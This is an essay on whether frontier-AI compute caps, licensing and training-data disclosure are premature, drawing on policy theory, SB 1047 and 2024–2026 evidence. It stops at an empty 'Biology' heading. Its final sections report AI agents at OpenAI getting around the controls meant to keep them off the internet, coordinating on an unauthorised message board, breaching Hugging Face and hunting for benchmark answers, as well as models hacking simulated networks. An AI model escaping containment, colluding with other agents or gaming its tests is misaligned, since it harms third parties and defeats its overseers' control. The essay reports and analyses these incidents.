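# Compute Caps, Licensing and Training-Data Disclosure: Is It Too Early to Require Them?

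## What the three proposals would require

Few laws apply specifically to companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Legislators, researchers and some of these companies have proposed three kinds of binding rule. The first would cap the computing power used to train a model. The second would require developers to get a license before they train or release their most capable models. The third would require them to disclose their training data. Much of the argument over these rules is about timing. Many critics accept that the rules may become necessary but think current systems do not yet justify them. Supporters reply that a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late.

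### Training compute

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts those numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. People write these very large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

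Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

Lawmakers care about this count because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Scaling laws describe how prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers add compute, along with more data and a bigger model. Practical abilities rise too, but much less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and not from any sudden change in the model.

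Compute is also a practical measure for regulators. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Reaching the top levels costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Compute is still a rough measure of what a model can do. According to estimates in the same article, better methods (gains in algorithmic efficiency) have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Cheap techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, and a few are equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Some small models are also dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the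 least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. For such reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and testing.

### One developer, four rules

The three proposals make four rules, because rules about compute come in two forms with very different consequences. The developer with the 87-day run has a plan, a data set and a building full of chips, but hasn't started the run yet.

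A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties begin. An authority may punish a developer that skips those duties, but crossing the threshold is not in itself grounds for stopping a run, so this one goes ahead. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, one-thirtieth of this run. Above that level, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The earliest working threshold was in the United States, where President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

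A compute cap forbids developers from using more than a set amount of compute, or from devoting more than a set share of it to one purpose. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would rule out the run as planned. The developer could not gain approval by filing a form or passing a test, so it would have to shrink the run to a third of its planned size or give it up. Some designs allow narrow exceptions, for instance for a multinational safety consortium or for a model with strong evidence of safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty along these lines, which would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications available. The institute is a non-profit organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

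Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, so the developer must apply and wait. Proposals differ on when approval is needed. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposal that never became law, would have required a safety plan and a permit for high-compute models before training or deployment. A framework from four US senators (Romney, Reed, Moran and King) would require a licence before deployment. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants three tiers of licence above critical compute levels, with checks before, during and after development. Officials can't examine a model before it is trained. Waiting until just before release lets them examine it, but by then the finished model is on the company's servers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it.

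People often say "licensing" when they mean blocking power. Under licensing, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it, whereas under a blocking power, it can be released without permission unless an authority or court stops it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would create a blocking power and let only a federal judge use it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes closer to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above 10^26 operations would have to put their models through government testing before release or pay daily fines. The US government has also stopped models without a licensing law. CNA reports that in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend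 its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

A training-data disclosure rule requires the developer to write down, at some point, what data went into a model. It does not change the schedule for training, testing or release, and disclosure alone gives nobody the power to stop a model. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the EU has its own data rule. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to give officials the training data itself on request.

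Training-data disclosure is different from the safety disclosures that California and New York have written into law. Those cover safety frameworks, which describe how a company handles severe risks, and system cards, which report how a model did in testing. The framework Anthropic published under California's SB 53, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and how the company protects the model's trained parameters. A company could publish all of that without disclosing its data sources.

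Different rules can use the same compute figure. The figure 10^26 triggered reporting under the Biden order and would trigger compulsory testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It could also serve as a cap. People who attack "compute limits" may therefore not disagree with people who defend "compute thresholds".

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Most of these rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Each text defines this group differently. Suppose the developer above has earned $400 million a year for the past three years, all of it from AI, and spent $900 million a year on AI development.

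The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would cover the company. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute line and that over three years has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. (The filed text prints the compute line as "10✖26", literally 260 operations; *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the intended 10^26.) Seven weeks earlier, the same sponsors released a discussion draft that set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The company falls outside that draft's definition.

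The proposal from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research and development budget of more than $1 billion. That definition includes Anthropic and its biggest rivals. The imagined company would fall outside this proposal too, although its model is thirty times over the compute threshold.

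### Too early, never, or now

Calling a rule premature means claiming that it is wrong for the systems that exist now but may be right for more capable systems later. Someone who accepts only the first part is making a different argument.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made an early case for exempting less capable models. It argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, because the risks of existing systems seemed in line with those of other internet technologies. Far more powerful systems, it argued, would need an international authority. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the exemption, which would have covered the products it was selling. The argument is coherent, but it was about the models of 2023, and anyone who repeats it in December 2026 has to make the case again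 for current models.

Anyone who calls a rule premature should be able to name a finding that would make it timely. If no finding would, the objection is to the rule itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to compute-based rules themselves. It calls the model a "decidedly suboptimal" target for regulation because much of a system's capability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, and because definitions based on training compute may quickly go out of date. This objection would still hold if models became more dangerous, and faster progress makes it stronger.

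ControlAI and Scher and colleagues want strong rules now. They and the "too early" camp agree that dangerous enough systems would justify such rules, but disagree about how close those systems are and how far in advance a government has to act.

Anthropic's position is somewhere in the middle. It supported the state laws that made companies publish their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* now calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and asks for government power to block or deter dangerous releases. It also suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as capabilities advance and the supply of qualified evaluators grows, since there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. That shortage is a separate reason for calling a rule early. If models are still fairly harmless, the rule can wait for more capable ones, but waiting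 won't fix a shortage of people competent to run it, and a government could start training them today.

Each rule has to be judged separately, because someone could consistently think that training-data disclosure is overdue, licensing is premature and a compute cap would be a bad idea at any time.

### The law in December 2026

The EU and California have rules in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the federal draft came out in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On China, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says only that discussions in policy circles hint at similar measures.

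| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: testing, security and incident duties above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California | SB 53 (safety frameworks) and AB 2013 (training-data summaries) | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act: safety frameworks and system cards | Passed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier model safety bill | Passed in 2026 |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act; Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Proposed |
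| China | Compute thresholds | Possibly under discussion |

The line for Congress is the most likely to change. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and will take control in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors must reintroduce them.

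Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a House vote in December. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without him. The rival texts differ partly on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Trahan's new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. Anthropic's draft, which would also override some state laws, is competing for sponsors. It is unclear which committee would handle these proposals. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

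## Why acting early and acting late can both be mistakes

Sponsors whose bills lapse in January 2027 will spend months restarting them. Supporters will see that delay as a loss, but critics can reasonably see it as a gain because members of Congress will know more about AI when they vote. Governments faced the same trade-off with cars, drugs and chemicals, and both sides of the AI debate draw on arguments from those cases.

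### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

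Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Today the damage is well known, but changing the car would mean changing the many things that depend on it. Control also becomes harder politically, because companies and users with a stake in a technology resist it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out.

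Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and can undo it at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth paying for. A government that couldn't foresee air pollution in 1908 couldn't have budgeted for monitoring it either. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because with most technologies people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast the petrol car's in 1908.

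As of 2026, researchers and companies have named particular dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and they test for them, but they disagree about how bad these dangers will get and how soon. When knowledge is this limited, it makes sense to prefer rules that lawmakers can fix later over rules they have to get right the first time. A reporting duty is fairly easy to amend, while a compute cap set by treaty would be much harder to change because every government that signed would have to agree.

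### What regulators cannot know

Some people doubt that officials would choose well even with more time. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy runs largely on knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. A shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty can act on that knowledge but can't usefully report it to a ministry, because official statistics have to lump together things that differ in important ways.

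Training compute doesn't measure how useful or dangerous a model is. If two training runs each use 10^26 FLOP, one may still produce a far more useful model than the other, or a far more dangerous one. An official enforcing a cap below that level would have to reject both without knowing what either was worth.

Hayek's argument against central planning made an exception for scientific knowledge, where he allowed that well-chosen experts might know best (though someone still has to choose them). Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen is mostly a scientific question, unlike how much a three-month delay would hurt a hospital that wants to use the model. His argument is therefore stronger against caps than against safety testing. It barely applies to disclosure, which requires companies to share information but leaves business decisions to them.

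Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is mostly about who should decide, since waiting five years won't gather that knowledge into one office. It becomes an argument about timing only when the facts are changing so fast that a rule is out of date before it takes effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case about 2023 and 2024, citing both Hayek and Collingridge. The company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them, so he thinks a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that turn out not to matter are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

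### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact version of the case for delay. It rests on quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. For example, a developer can build on a stretch of wilderness next year instead of now, but can't restore it after building. Waiting can therefore be better even when building looks worthwhile on current estimates. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how this idea relates to later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who found a similar value in delaying business investments.

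Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 6 if a danger is real and −4 if it isn't, and the odds are even. Passing the law now is worth 1 on average, which is better than having no law. But if a year of testing would settle whether the danger is real, waiting is better still. The legislature would then pass the law only if it was needed, and the delay might reduce the law's value from 6 to 5. Waiting would therefore be worth 5 half the time and nothing the other half, or 2.5 on average.

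This result depends on the law being permanent. If the legislature can repeal a mistaken law after a year, after losing only 0.5, passing it now is worth 2.75, which is better than waiting. The result also depends on the delay doing little damage. Suppose a year's delay does 5 units of damage instead of 1 when the danger is real, because some of the harm can't be undone. Waiting is then worth only 0.5, and even the permanent law is a better choice.

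The argument counted against the developer in the wilderness case, but opponents of AI rules use it against the legislator, which is reasonable up to a point. The OECD accepts that both a policy's costs and the loss of the benefits it gives up can be irreversible. Its example of an irreversible cost is money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, a company can't recover what it spent complying with a bad rule. But some harms from AI are just as permanent. Once an AI developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, no government can recall the copies.

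Laws also vary in how long they last. President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted about 15 months before his successor revoked it. A licensing statute would probably last much longer, because the agency that ran it and the companies that already held licences would have reasons to defend it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early choices about design and governance can shape a technology for a long time, as they did with the internet, and argues for building in safety early for that reason. The lasting effect of early choices is an equally good reason to be careful about which rules come first.

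### A break-even model

A simple model shows when starting early pays. Its figures are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for AI.

Suppose a rule costs *c* a year while in force. A danger will appear in *T* years and then do harm worth *h* a year, of which the rule would prevent a fraction *e*. The policy lag, the time between recognising the need for a rule and having it in force, is *L* years, where *L* is at most *T*.

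Take *c* = 1, *T* = 3 and *L* = 2. A legislature that starts now has its rule in year 2, a year before the danger appears. A legislature that waits for the danger starts in year 3 and has its rule in year 5. The early starter pays for the rule for three extra years, from year 2 to year 5, at a cost of *cT* = 3. There is harm to avert only in the last two of those years, so it saves *ehL*, or 2*eh*. Starting now pays if

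*ehL* > *cT*.

If the rule works perfectly (*e* = 1), the harm has to exceed 1.5 a year. If lawmakers aim the early rule badly and it averts only half the harm, the break-even point rises to 3. The table shows how it changes with the other quantities.

| Years until danger (*T*) | Policy lag (*L*) | Share of harm averted (*e*) | Harm per year above which starting now pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
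| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

The last row matters because a government that can get a rule into force in six months has a much stronger case for waiting than one that needs two years. People who think it is too early to regulate should therefore support hiring the staff and drafting the powers that governments would need to move fast.

If the lag is longer than the time until the danger, even a legislature that starts today will be late. But it will have its rule *T* years sooner than one that waits, and the rule will avert harm in each of those years. Starting now is therefore worthwhile whenever *eh* exceeds *c*. That is also the condition for the rule being worth having at all, so "too early" is not a separate objection in this case.

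The model treats *e* as fixed, although lawmakers who wait may learn enough to write a better rule. It also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that a legislature with a badly aimed rule replaces it by year 5. Suppose the harm is 4 a year and the early rule averts half of it. Starting early leaves the country ahead by 1 in year 5. After that, the bad rule averts 2 a year less than a good one would, so if nobody fixes it, the gain is gone in six months.

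The model also leaves out uncertainty about *T*. Not knowing when a danger will arrive isn't necessarily a reason to hurry, though people often assume it is. Suppose the danger is equally likely to appear in one year or in five, so the average is still three. If it appears in one, the early law comes too late to help for the first year. If it appears in five, the law burdens the country for years before it is needed. With a perfect rule, this uncertainty raises the break-even harm from 1.5 to 2.

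A more serious omission is unbounded harm. The model treats harm as a steady yearly amount, which suits fraud or network attacks but not human extinction. If the possible harm is treated as unlimited, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite burden a rule imposes. Any rule that might reduce that chance would then pass the test, even a very badly designed one, so the formula can't help choose between rules. Someone who fears extinction would still have to argue about how likely it is and whether a cap or a licence would reduce that likelihood more.

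### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act passed 35 months later, in March 2024, and enforcement against general-purpose models began 29 months after that, in August 2026. The whole process took five years and four months.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists several bills in other countries that have fared no better. Canada's AI and Data Act, from 2022, failed in committee. A Brazilian bill from 2023 passed the Senate in December 2024 and was still awaiting further action two months later. New York has been quicker, but its RAISE Act, passed in 2025, takes effect only in January 2027. Governments can move fast when they act by order, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a president can also withdraw an order quickly.

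AI has changed a great deal over the same period. A common measure is the task horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80% of the time. Doubling every four months would produce a 64-fold increase in two years. If models could manage 15-minute tasks when a legislature opened hearings, those available when the law took effect two years later could manage 16-hour tasks.

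That figure is uncertain. METR's January 2026 estimate was faster, at 89 days, while its figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level. Being able to do longer tasks also doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. Even at seven months per doubling, though, capabilities would have doubled about nine times between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement.

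If passing a law takes that long and the danger is three years off, even a legislature that started today would not have a law in force in time. This is the strongest argument for starting early. But the same history also supports waiting. The Commission's draft of April 2021 came out before ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations. If the Act had passed within a year, it would have left out the systems that people now most want it to cover.

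### The dispute over evidence

In September 2024, during the argument over the California safety bill SB 1047, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement on what lawmakers should know before they act. They wrote that the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also said there was no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in the Biden order and the AI Act.

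They still wanted governments to act. They expected much riskier models soon, and they favoured transparency requirements, perhaps a registry of capable models, and an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

Others have used similar language to oppose legislation outright. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argued against departing from existing regulation until researchers understand the marginal risks.

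Casper and colleagues think this kind of demand for evidence easily becomes an excuse for delay. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence" alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They report that industries facing rules on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change also called for more research. They also point out that five of the statement's seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI or data companies that the statement did not disclose.

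The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because doctors had already documented the harm from smoking by 1965, whereas opponents of SB 1047 were disputing a forecast. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that an argument is wrong. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led them to look for it.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that a government that waits for evidence without requiring anyone to produce it may wait indefinitely. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may later be used against them in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space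 shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) complained that economists treated whatever they could measure as important and disregarded the rest. Officials who regulate by FLOP alone make the same mistake, as do people who count only measured harm as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts modelling, simulation, historical cases and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as evidence alongside observed harm. By that standard, a laboratory test in which a model breaks into a network counts as evidence even if nobody has suffered a loss.

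Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds to work out what governments can do before they have enough evidence about the risks. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to delay process rules, because governments come to understand the risks through them.

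They list 15 measures of this sort, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing resources and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of them, while the United States and Britain each met one, a government AI institute. They call the downside of requiring registration above a compute threshold "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration, but they give no cost figures, and an outside risk assessment takes much more work than registration.

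The two groups are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests. Both want more transparency, and neither thinks ignorance alone justifies a ban. The main omission in Bommasani and colleagues' statement is how much evidence would be enough for a committal rule. They do propose a blueprint that would match particular findings to particular responses, which would be a partial answer.

Under this division, a compute cap and the power to refuse a licence are both plainly substantive. Both need strong evidence of danger, or an argument that the harm would be too sudden and too permanent to wait for that evidence. Training-data disclosure is a process rule, so the objection that nobody has yet proved a danger has little force against it. Its critics need to object to the burden it imposes or question whether it would reveal anything useful. A compute threshold counts as substantive or process depending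 on the duty it triggers.

Amodei explains Anthropic's move from transparency laws to a blocking power in much the same way. He says the company wanted the evidence from those laws to guide more precise legislation later, and he now thinks "the risks are clearly here".

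## The evidence of danger, from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic called AI catastrophes "still hypothetical" two years before Amodei wrote that the risks were here. It was commenting on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Several of the bill's opponents said it came too soon, and people on both sides made predictions, some of which can now be checked.

### What SB 1047 required

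The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

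Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets blacked out. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

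Developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, so this wasn't licensing. But the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer before anyone was harmed.

### The argument in 2024

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told Newsom that the requirements were "premature" and would duplicate federal work. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill five weeks later. In his veto message, he wrote that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and objected that the bill wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI capabilities were heading.

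He then commissioned one from researchers including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had vocally opposed the bill, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The group's work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Most of the other objections had little to do with timing. Newsom thought the bill might give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, argued that developers can't predict every misuse of their models. She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would put programmers off open-source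 models, which universities depend on.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, wrote in Time that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker can't control which. His one argument about timing was that people still understood AI's uses poorly, so governments should pay for research into possible harms before legislating against the harmful uses.

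Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, made the fullest argument about timing. In its first letter, in July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood. The bill would have let the state sue companies over inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted companies to publish plans of their own design and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted companies to have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

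Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, though not that one. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a second letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It roughly forecast that serious misuse of AI, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, might be possible in one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027. It also roughly forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, once the industry had worked out what good practice was.

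Supporters mostly replied that the bill asked for too little to be premature. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called it a "bare minimum" that left companies to assess their own risks, in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, helped to arrange the article. Bengio pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. The final text has the same limit, so Li's worry about a kill switch in software that people had already downloaded looks mistaken. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus answered her point about misuse by saying that developers would not have to predict every use, only take reasonable precautions against a few extreme ones. Marcus is best known for doubting the grander claims about language models, so his support shows that people could back the bill without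 believing the boldest forecasts.

Bengio also argued that a law passed after a dangerous open-weight model is released comes too late for that model, because nobody can recall it.

Some opponents predicted that companies would leave California. Senator Scott Wiener told Fortune (2024) that this was a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. The bill never became law, so the prediction can't be checked. After the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* quoted him complaining that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

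### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Newsom wanted a forecast of AI capabilities, and the clearest change in those since 2024 has been in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones.

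One set of tests uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a flaw in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the AI Security Institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved,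 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six may be partly luck. It is much more certain that a model can now finish the attack. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is the least realistic part of the test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. At a real company, a failed attempt could set off an alarm. The institute therefore had good evidence that models could take over weakly defended networks, but not that they could beat a competent security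 team.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then got into Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

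METR reviewed the agents' actions and reported in August that about 1,200 of them, all supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The models seem to have been trying to get a good test score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's data sets for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

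It is reassuring that the models' goal was not to do damage, but this also means that a model can attack a company without a malicious goal or a malicious user. That weakens Ng's comparison with electric motors. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so a law about how customers use AI would not have covered it.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries about what a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do. Within 6 to 12 months, he writes, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI. But he does give a timeframe, so by September 2027 people will know whether anything like this has happened.

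### Breaches in badly run tests

Other companies had similar incidents, which Amodei describes as less severe than OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that models from Anthropic, Amodei's company, had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches during tests.

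Sceptics point out that many of these incidents happened in misconfigured tests. Suppose a company tells a model to hack a practice target but has mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. If the model then attacks a real system, it has good reason to think that system is part of the exercise. The attack is mostly evidence of careless testing, and only weak evidence of how the same model would behave for an ordinary customer with normal safeguards on. The objection applies to Anthropic's breaches, which happened in misconfigured tests.

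This argument is weaker for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had set up controls and the models got around them. Careless testing is also dangerous in itself when the model under test can hack, and a law could require companies to test more carefully. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible.

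### Biology

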